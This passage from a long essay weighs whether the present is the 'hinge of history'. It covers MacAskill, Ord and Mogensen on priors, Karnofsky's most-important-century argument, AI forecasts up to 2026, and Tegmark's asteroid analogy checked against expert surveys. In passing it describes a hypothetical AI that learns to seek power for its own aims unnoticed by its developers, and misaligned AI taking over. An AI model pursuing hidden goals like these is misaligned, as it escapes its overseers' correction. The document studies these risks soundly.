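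MacAskill answered that this felt like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. By Laplace's rule, the first human being should have given even odds to being the strongest person who would ever live. If only three people were ever going to live, the chances it assigns them would add up to three quarters, although one of them must be the strongest. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, but would use it where an early event rules out later ones. That restriction is fair, but it makes his 5 per cent the chance of a decisive event, whereas MacAskill wanted to know whether anyone could do something about it. Ord also admitted that his rule has a poor record, since it would have given odds of about 2,000 to 1 that the event had already occurred.

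Early centuries can be given more weight without accepting Laplace's rule, and MacAskill agreed that they deserve it. Modest extra weight changes the result a great deal. Suppose there is an even chance that the most influential of the 10,000 centuries is among the first hundred, which include ours. Each of those hundred then has a prior probability of 1 in 200. The same evidence about AI or engineered diseases, with the same Bayes factor of 100, now raises the probability that ours is the most influential century to about 33 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in the earlier calculation.

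In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects to how MacAskill states the claim. MacAskill's version assumes a vast future, so anyone who knew it to be true would also know that humanity will survive for a very long time, and would have no reason to work against extinction this century. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that survival is in doubt.

Mogensen's remedy is to say that the *expected* number of future people is vast. But this undoes the arithmetic behind the low prior. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that there are 10,000 centuries, counting this one. The expected number is about 9,000, and it is tempting to conclude that the chance of this being the most influential century still to come is 1 in 9,000. The correct method is to work out the chance in each case and then average:

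0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.1

The answer is about 10 per cent. Using MacAskill's figures for the number of people, Mogensen finds that the same correction multiplies the prior by more than ten trillion.

Nearly all of that 10 per cent, however, comes from the case in which no later century exists to compare with ours. If humanity survives, the chance is still 1 in 10,000. Parfit's view covers that case too, because he held that if people survive the next few centuries, those centuries will have been the decisive ones in a very long history. MacAskill points out that anyone who believes this and doesn't think extinction almost certain must give MacAskill's version of the claim a substantial probability. Mogensen's correction removes an oddity in MacAskill's wording, but defenders of the hinge claim still need a reason to think early centuries are more likely to be the most influential.

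The claim that this is the most influential time needs much less support if the question is the practical one of whether to spend resources now or save them. Nobody can send resources to the year 500,000, and MacAskill concedes that the relevant comparison is with people who might actually receive them, perhaps over the next thousand years. Ben Snodin's forum post *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* calculates a prior on this basis. If there will be one 20-year period in the next thousand years when it is right to spend instead of save, the prior chance that we are in it now is 1 in 50. That is a reason for some scepticism, but ordinary evidence can overcome it.

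### Whether later people will be better placed

In his other objection, which does not depend on a prior, MacAskill compares people today with a well-educated European of 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that mice formed by themselves in piles of straw. Such a person knew nothing of the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes and could not have reduced it. Most of their contemporaries accepted slavery and thought it right to torture heretics. If this person had wanted to help people in the far future, they would have done better to pass their money down to us than to spend it on their best guess.

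The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, but MacAskill thinks the same conclusion holds. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Knowledge will presumably keep growing, and there is still much to learn, such as how well civilisation would recover from a very large disaster and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. People today should therefore expect their successors to do more good with the same resources. Parfit thought that ethics without religion was at a very early stage and might progress a long way, which MacAskill finds hard to reconcile with the claim that this is the most influential time.

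In another comment on the 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman disputed the trend. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good had discussed very capable AI, and far-sighted people in the early twentieth century feared engineered plagues. Hardly anyone was working on either problem, so one more person could have made an unusual difference. Founding a field such as AI safety does more good per person than making it 1 per cent larger. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than now for another altruist to work directly on long-run risks. If he is right, influence rose from 1600 until some point in the twentieth century and has since begun to fall, so extending the recent trend gives the opposite of MacAskill's conclusion.

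Mogensen adds that the trend is itself surprising by MacAskill's own standards. It makes people today more influential than the roughly 100 billion who came before them, and the first objection was that we should doubt claims to such a special position.

Mogensen also finds "influential" ambiguous. MacAskill says that the expected good of an act depends on our own probabilities, not those of the person who acts. But judged by our probabilities, someone in 1600 could have done a great deal of good if they had known what to choose. Their ignorance and bad morals affected what they would have done, but the better acts were still open to them. Mogensen suggests asking instead how much good a person would have done if they had tried to do the most good, choosing by their own beliefs, with the result judged by ours.

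He finds the distinction between spending and investing harder to fix. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, yet he seems to count changing a society's lasting values, for instance through religious institutions, as direct spending. The natural alternative, defining investment as whatever pays off in the distant future, would make everything people do for the sake of that future an investment, so they would have no choice between spending and investing.

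Mogensen argues that, even with the terms settled, MacAskill tracks the wrong quantity through history. Someone with money today has to compare spending it now with investing it now. Someone with money in 1600 was probably bad at both. If spending and investing have always been equally good and have improved together, that improvement gives no reason to prefer investing. For them to stay equal, enough invested money would have to be lost or misused before reaching later, wiser people to cancel the advantage of leaving it to them, which is easy to imagine over several centuries.

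### Spending now or investing for later

The dispute matters most to people who give money or time to help the far future. They can fund work against existential risk today or build up a fund and a movement for their successors to use. MacAskill calculates that money earning 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the fund, the fund's share of the economy also rises sevenfold. In a future of billions of years, a delay of two centuries does almost no harm by itself. A donor who takes these figures at face value should therefore spend now only if a pound does 17,000 times as much good today as it would in 200 years.

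The figures assume that the fund lasts and that its managers stay faithful to its purpose. One commenter on the 2019 post knew of no reliable way to pass resources to future centuries. If the fund has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving intact, a pound spent today has to do only 170 times as much good as a future pound. Wealth can also grow outside such a fund. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post, imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who invest it themselves at 7 per cent. By 2126 their portfolios would be worth $8.68 trillion.

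Funders can also divide their money between spending now and saving for later. The first grants in a neglected field usually do more good than later ones. Shulman notes that on one common assumption about how returns diminish, a period with ten times the usual influence justifies ten times the usual spending, which still leaves money for other periods. In 2019 he estimated that effective altruists (people in a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) were already saving most of their resources, and were spending perhaps 1 or 2 per cent a year if one counts the wealth of people who will join later. MacAskill agreed that the movement was mainly investing, but thought this was more by accident than by plan. He favoured a mixture of spending and investing.

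Someone can accept that we live in an unusually influential period and still see no urgency this year. MacAskill thinks the best argument that we live at the hinge of history is the speed of economic and technological change, and Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument in *Most important century*. Even growth of 2 per cent a year could not continue for 10,000 years, because the economy would then need to produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be a brief phase, and people are more likely to develop a decisive technology while they are inventing many. But this is as good a reason to expect the decisive moment in 2126 as in 2026. MacAskill concluded in 2020 that we are probably not the most influential people, though he thought it quite possible that those people will be alive at some point in the next few millennia.

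Even a donor who is confident that the decisive year will be 2045 may have no urgent reason to spend now. Money invested at 5 per cent a year will have grown about two and a half times by then, and the donor will know more about how to use it. Spending now would be urgent if it paid for something that money could not buy in 2045, such as a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, or research whose stages have to follow one another.

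### How MacAskill's view has changed

By 2025 MacAskill had moved a long way towards the position he once doubted. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of an intelligence explosion soon after, in which AI systems would speed up AI research and then technology in general.

He described his earlier argument as "outside view" reasoning, which is based on how rare special moments are and on the assumption that broad trends will continue. "Inside view" reasoning is based on how a particular process works. He had informally compared the two since then, and thought that people who took the inside view had better predicted the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He wished he had kept a formal score. Without one,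 a list of successes is weak evidence, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, do not share many of his present views.

His argument about investment is stronger because it singles out the present decade, which growth in general does not, and so fills the gap he had found in the case for the hinge. Companies are raising their spending on AI so quickly that it is going from a tiny part of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, since no industry can grow faster than the economy for ever. If more spending brings more progress, progress should be unusually fast over the next five to ten years.

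Rapid progress gives people influence only if they can steer what happens and know roughly where to steer. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, along with a quick succession of decisions that are hard to reverse. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, a scramble for resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. In the interview, MacAskill illustrated the speed by imagining the century since 1925 compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

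This also changes the argument from growing knowledge. The wiser successors might now be AI systems only a few years away, so one could leave the hard questions to them. MacAskill thinks that is right for many questions but not all, because people will have to make some decisions before they have trustworthy AI advice, and governments may be slow to use it. He recommends slowing the explosion down, not hurrying to build the technology.

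His recent work is mostly about what to do soon. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists pieces from 2026 on what character AI systems should have and on an international project to build AGI. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), he proposes that countries which verifiably pause development send delegates to draft treaties on the spread of AI, resources in space and the protection of democracy. They would do this before any one country gains a lead that others cannot reverse.

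In 2019 Ord argued for much higher odds that this is the decisive century, but he is now the more sceptical of the two about an intelligence explosion, as his interview with Wiblin shows. The disagreement is about how AI research will go.

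## The most important century: Karnofsky's argument from advanced AI

In a 2021 series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that the twenty-first century could be the most important in human history. He based this case for urgency on the future of AI research. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was by then joint head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. 80,000 Hours reported that he hoped to explain part of the thinking behind the foundation's long-term grants and to encourage more people to join the effort.

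In the collected edition, *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky divides the thesis into two parts. The first is that people will develop technologies this century that end the dominance of humans in their present form, so this is the last chance to shape that change. The second is that whatever takes over, perhaps digital people or misaligned AI, will build stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. Unlike Ord's ledge, the phrase "most important century" doesn't imply that safety lies beyond it.

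### From automated science to a settled galaxy

Karnofsky's argument starts with PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), his term in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* for an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. PASTA need not match people at other intellectual work, so it could fall short of AGI.

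PASTA would matter because it could restart a feedback loop that, in his view, drove the economy for most of history. More food fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. An illustration on Cold Takes begins with eight units of food and eight ideas. Each idea raises output by half, so together they raise it about 26-fold, to 205 units, which feed 205 people with 205 ideas. The loop stopped a couple of centuries ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. With PASTA, extra resources would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas, including ideas for making AI systems better and cheaper.

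A burst of invention might then lead to digital people, conscious minds made of software that can be copied or run at different speeds. Whoever designed their virtual surroundings could make a society reset itself whenever a certain religion lost its dominance. This is one way a single set of values might last for billions of years. PASTA systems might also have aims of their own. If developers reward a system for advancing technology, it may learn that it tends to get more reward when it controls more electric power. It might then pursue electric power for its own sake, and people might not notice the difference until the system was very capable.

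In posts he added to the series, Karnofsky admitted that he could have said more about two steps, lock-in and how complete the automation has to be. Critics have added that his definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much research would speed up. AI might do every human task in research and still speed it up only modestly if experiments and clinical trials took as long as before.

### The plane on the runway

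In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky approaches the same conclusion through economic history. He calculates that growth of 2 per cent a year could last about 8,200 more years before reaching a limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit within 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up until it reaches the limit, or end in a catastrophe. Scientific discoveries are also concentrated in recent centuries. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500.

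Some readers objected that people could keep improving the quality of life without using more material, and Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already allowed that technology might one day support several of today's world economies on each atom. But he argued that this would require a transformation of society far beyond any in history, so it would hardly count as business as usual.

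Karnofsky compares the world to passengers on a plane accelerating down a runway. They discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable and whose fault the noise is, although "there isn't enough runway to do this much longer". The image suggests that something will happen within seconds, but his own calculation makes the runway 8,200 years long, not much shorter than the history of civilisation. On its own, the growth argument implies that this is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, so the image fits only if growth is about to speed up.

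Economic history gives some support to the idea of explosive growth. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to the history of the world economy that implies explosive growth by some date between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky used the curve to show that an explosion is not absurd, not as his main forecast. But growth has been steady for two centuries, and Magnus Vinding, in *The future of growth*, uses similar physical limits to argue for growth rates near zero. Karnofsky's case for this century in particular depends on when people will build the right kind of AI.

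### Why every view of the future is strange

Karnofsky was sceptical for years because he thought the idea that "our time is special" was too convenient. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he answers this objection by describing the alternatives.

Someone who thinks that people will settle the galaxy, but only after 500 or 100,000 years, still believes that we live at the start of the brief period in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to populated. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, this view and Karnofsky's are less than a pixel apart. Someone who thinks people will never settle the galaxy has to believe something else odd, such as that the technology will always be impossible, that nobody will ever use it, or that humanity will die out without leaving behind any AI that could spread in its place. Karnofsky gives possibilities of this kind a combined probability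 above 50 per cent, but thinks it would be strange to be almost certain of them.

He traces the strangeness to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. He thinks the best explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that our species has already taken the least likely steps. An opinion column at Common Dreams (2021) presented this to general readers as the idea that people "at this particular moment" are deciding whether billions of stars will be populated.

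The "moment" in the column is shorter than the period Karnofsky's argument covers. His comparison is a good reply to someone who dismisses the whole subject as too strange to be true. It is a weaker reply to MacAskill's low prior, which concerns one period among many, because the period that Karnofsky shows to be special could last 100,000 years. He concedes that someone who expects such a long wait does not have the same urgent reason to act in this generation.

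### The forecasts of 2021

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that he needs evidence to single out our century. If people will probably begin to settle the galaxy within a thousand centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters. He gives ours a 15 to 30 per cent chance. Raising the probability that far requires evidence with a Bayes factor of roughly 175 to 430.

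His colleagues at Open Philanthropy supplied part of this by asking what someone would predict if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had spent, and that they had not yet succeeded. The method extends the kind of rule that Ord borrowed from Laplace. Because the field began in about 1956, the next few decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made, so success in that time would be more likely than it would be after thousands of years of failure.

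Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework influenced Karnofsky's forecasts most. As he explains on Cold Takes, the method is to estimate how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and then when someone could afford it. In 2021 no model was even 1 per cent as big as a human brain, measured by the computations each performs.

| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
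|---|---|---|---|
| Length and scale of past effort | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

If transformative AI did arrive this century, Karnofsky gave at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in events. If that happened, he gave at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Combined with his probability that transformative AI would arrive this century, these estimates give about 33 per cent for the first outcome and 17 per cent for the second.

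Karnofsky wrote in an email, published as Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), that specific arguments for transformative AI arriving after 2100 were close to nonexistent. Their absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he had himself said that AI forecasting had no established field of experts, and people who think a question is premature seldom write papers on it.

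Critics also complain that "importance" has no agreed measure, so nobody can compare two centuries and show that the claim is false. Karnofsky in effect replies in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, where he says he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call. He would still think his general idea right if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the superlative, and the claims left to dispute are the forecasts and the two conditional probabilities.

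### Vigilance before action

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky declined to make the usual call to action because he did not know which actions would help. People who fear that someone will build AI carelessly want to slow its development, while those who fear that the wrong government or company will build it first may want to speed up a developer they prefer. Each group can regard the other's work as harmful.

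The choice between them depends partly on how hard alignment is, and specialists disagreed widely about that. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents gave a chance below 5 per cent that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, while others gave a chance above 95 per cent.

He therefore asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He wanted them to take actions that seemed helpful on any view, such as alignment research, and otherwise to prepare by learning about AI, moving towards relevant careers and meeting others who shared the concern. He also asked them to fill in a form with their skills and interests, so that he or his colleagues could find them when a suitable job came up.

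The runway image suits this advice better than his later advice, since passengers can look out of the window but cannot fly the plane. In *Implications of The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky admitted that the original series had said little about what people could do today, and promised to be more specific. Early in 2023 he published posts on how people could help through their jobs and by spreading messages, along with *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023). A listing of his blog at ooh.directory has only one post for 2024, "Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century".

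Karnofsky was recruiting from the start, as the form shows, but at first for work he could not yet name. He was also patient in his career advice. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he argued that it is worth becoming excellent at almost anything, even if it never leads to a job in effective altruism, because people who do so meet other capable people whom they can influence. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he named four priorities: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI laboratory, and information security.

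By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described 39 projects he wanted to see. They include training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, preventing anyone from building secret loyalties into a model, and training AI systems to do alignment research. He said such projects have clear goals, so people can tell whether they have succeeded. He now called it "insane" not to have at least tried for a job in AI safety. He rated humanity's handling of AGI close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, but gave roughly a 50% chance that things would go well even if people stayed reckless.

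This is much closer to a call to action, and the main reason he gives is that there is more useful work to do. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. That stake is relevant to his argument that, for many people, a company like Anthropic is the best place to work. He does add that outside groups can have just as much effect, and that the risk cannot become low without government policy.

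### The pace reported in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, forecasters were arguing about the specific year in which advanced AI would arrive. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

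Targets of this kind have recently been fairly accurate, although a company's target is not a neutral forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who took a company leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would usually have been right. Stretching OpenAI's target by the same factor puts the automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031.

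All of those dates fall before 2036. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by then at more than 10 per cent, and said that the steadiness of economic growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts that early. His figure now looks low, though the two forecasts concern different things, since PASTA has to advance all of science and technology and OpenAI's system is meant to advance deep learning and alignment.

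Some evidence also suggests that the feedback loop has started within AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by her colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. They also judged that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace continued, though the published version omits much of their evidence.

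Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times faster to double the pace of progress. Progress also depends on computing power for training models and testing ideas, and the easy ideas run out sooner when people work faster. If she is right, the feedback loop exists but is strongly limited, a possibility that Karnofsky's definition of PASTA left open.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew a bolder conclusion from the same investigation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in their group, the AI Futures Project, now expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace a company's human AI researchers, unless someone deliberately slows development. Earlier in the year, the most bullish of them gave such a system an even chance of arriving before 2029.

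Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. AI systems may need data from other fields that is slow to collect before they can match the best human experts at nearly everything, and METR's investigation did not cover that step. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. His first point also applies to Karnofsky's argument, since an explosion in science needs progress in chemistry and biology as much as in AI.

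### A century or a few years

Karnofsky noticed that his unit of time was somewhat arbitrary. If change keeps speeding up, he wrote, a digital person in 2080 might claim to live in the most important decade, and that person's successors might speak of the most important day. His forecast was also more urgent than the word "century" suggests. Three quarters of the probability he gave to transformative AI by 2100 fell before 2060, within the working life of a reader who was in their twenties when he wrote.

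Still, slow work makes sense if the period lasts decades. On Karnofsky's figures, someone who began a doctorate in 2021 had a little under a 90 per cent chance of at least 15 years before transformative AI arrived. That is enough time to train, found a research group and teach students. By Tadepalli's account, the AI Futures forecasters now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by the end of 2027. On that view, a doctorate begun in 2026 will quite likely finish too late to matter, and it makes more sense to do work that existing staff can do with existing tools, such as testing a model before its release or securing a company's computers.

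A forecast that little time remains does not settle whether to start work now or train first, unless people are confident in it. Suppose that someone can do one unit of useful work a year now, or train for five years and then do three units a year. Training is the better choice if more than seven and a half years remain. Now suppose that either three or 30 years remain, with equal probability. Starting at once yields 16.5 units on average, and training first yields 37.5, even though it yields nothing if only three years remain.

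Ord accepts that work may be worth more when time is short. In this example, the answer changes only if a year's work in the short case is worth more than 15 times as much as a year's work in the long one. That may be true of an engineer who can already find dangerous faults in a model before its release, but it is unlikely to be true of a first-year student.

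## The asteroid: a known threat and a slow response

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) asked TIME readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. One might expect governments to organise a mission to deflect it. Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers give AI the same chance of causing extinction, but that the most influential responses have been denial, mockery and resignation.

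Tegmark compared this to Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up*, in which two astronomers discover a comet on course for Earth and cannot get politicians, journalists or the public to care. McKay meant the film as a satire about climate change. Tegmark sorts common reactions to AI under headings that echo the film, such as "There is no asteroid" for the view that human-level AI is impossible. He puts the argument that a pause would let China win under "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", and replies that the race to superintelligence is probably a suicide race. In a later interview, TIME's *Max Tegmark*, he again chose the film as the best depiction of where AI is heading.

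Tegmark's comparison is strongest as a claim about proportion. It requires only the principle that a given chance of extinction deserves the same seriousness whatever its cause. Anyone who would act on a 10 per cent chance of extinction from an asteroid should therefore act on a 10 per cent chance from AI, or name a difference that matters. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons this way without a metaphor. If mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Gowers was unsure how worried to be, and had long worried more about climate change, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

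Used this way, the comparison depends on whether the two probabilities are similarly reliable and whether people could respond to the two dangers in similar ways.

### What the AI researchers were asked

Tegmark took his figure from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The research group wrote to about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave this outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. The median was 5 per cent, and a quarter of respondents answered zero.

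So "half" is a fair description of 48 per cent. But respondents were asked to assume that such machines would arrive, were given no date, and could count other disasters as "extremely bad". AI Impacts also put more direct questions to smaller random groups. In one group, the median estimate was 10 per cent for a failure to control AI that ends in extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of that group therefore put the chance at 10 per cent or more, which is close to what Tegmark reported.

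Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers.

| What researchers estimated | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines can do every task | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
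| Failure to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 10% | 21% | 19% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14% |

The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent. On the three direct questions, between 41 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. To be accurate today, Tegmark's sentence would need the figure "between two fifths and a half" and the added words "or a comparable disaster".

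Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. This is good evidence against a biased sample, but the matching medians are also a reason to doubt that the figure reflects much expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, likewise found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety.

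When people choose whether to attend an event, a survey's results can depend heavily on who comes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, the audience's median answer to a version of the same question was between 40 and 60 per cent.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported. His estimate set off a much larger public argument in September 2026. A Chinese news item, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, adds that he gave the figure as his personal view of the next ten years. He considered present models low-risk but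 feared a superintelligence that would arise when AI systems improve themselves, and he said that Anthropic had no solution yet for aligning one.

Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming than the survey medians, because it covers only extinction and only one decade. It may also be conditional. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds the words "without proper safeguards", which would make the estimate a warning about what happens if people do too little, rather than an unconditional forecast.

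Other well-known estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of the disaster at 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, says 10 to 20 per cent, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

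### How astronomers calculated the risk from 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile photographed an unknown asteroid, between 40 and 100 metres across, which astronomers named 2024 YR4. It was large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that, soon after the announcement, three separate monitoring centres found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

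Astronomers estimate an impact probability from photographs, each of which gives the asteroid's position in the sky with a small error. They find many slightly different orbits that fit all the positions, run each one forward to 2032, and work out what share hit the Earth. A tiny error in the asteroid's estimated speed produces an error in its position that grows over the years, mostly along its path, so by 2032 its possible positions form a long line in space.

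This is also why a probability can rise before it falls to zero. Suppose the line runs straight through the Earth, which is 12,742 kilometres wide, and every point on the line is equally likely. If the line is 1.27 million kilometres long, the Earth covers 1 per cent of it, so the chance of impact is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If further observations shorten it to 100,000 kilometres and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. The real calculation doesn't treat all points as equally likely, but the pattern is the same.

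The chance of an impact had passed 1 per cent by 27 January 2025. This raised the asteroid to level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the object's size. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a possible impact. The chance peaked at 3 per cent. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in February, and by the time they resumed, the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed some of the largest telescopes on Earth to see it. With those measurements they ruled out an impact in 2032 before the end of the month.

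The Moon remained a possible target, with an impact probability of about 4.3 per cent according to *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). A search for the asteroid in old images, *2024 YR4* (2026), put the next practical chance to observe it at 2028, too late to prepare a mission. But astronomers observed it sooner with the James Webb Space Telescope and ruled out a lunar impact as well, as *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports.

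Astronomers with the same measurements get nearly the same answer about whether an asteroid will hit Earth, and they agree in advance on which new measurements would change it. The study of AI risk has no equivalent. If half of astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10 per cent chance of hitting Earth while a quarter gave it zero, they would look for a mistake in somebody's calculation. Tegmark's imaginary poll attributes to astronomers the disagreement found among AI researchers.

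AI researchers' answers also depend on how questions are worded. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some rare events.

The film widens the gap by making its astronomers 99.78 per cent sure of a collision. Oxford University Press' *Do Look Up! Could a comet really kill us all?* points out that it usually takes years of observations to know an orbit that well. Anyone in the film who doubts the astronomers is a fool or has a motive for doing so. A machine-learning researcher who thinks that AI poses no risk of extinction may well be wrong, but is not ignoring a calculation like the astronomers', because none exists for AI.

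A danger can be large even if nobody can calculate it. Grace argues that every policy on AI relies on a guess about the future, and that a large group of informed people will often guess better than whoever is making the decision. She thinks the group's estimates justify urgent, more dedicated analysis, but she doesn't want anyone to act on the exact numbers. The response to 2024 YR4 supports her, because it consisted almost entirely of measurement. Observatories around the world gave up telescope time because of a 1 per cent chance of losing one city. By that standard, even a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 per cent should want far more work on testing AI systems and finding out what they can do.

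### A threat that people are building

When Tegmark wrote, a widely signed open letter had just asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months, and he was defending it. It would make no sense to propose a pause to someone worried about an asteroid, since the asteroid would keep coming. His image therefore hides the very measure he recommended. In his last paragraph he drops it and writes that humanity is racing toward a cliff, where there is still time to slow down and change course. (Whether readers respond differently to a danger that approaches them and one that they approach is a question for experiments.)

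After Hubinger's statement, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that lawmakers, investors and ordinary people were now asking why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us. The question concerns developers' conduct, which has no counterpart in the asteroid story. Developers could decide not to train a system, or hold a finished one back until they understood it.

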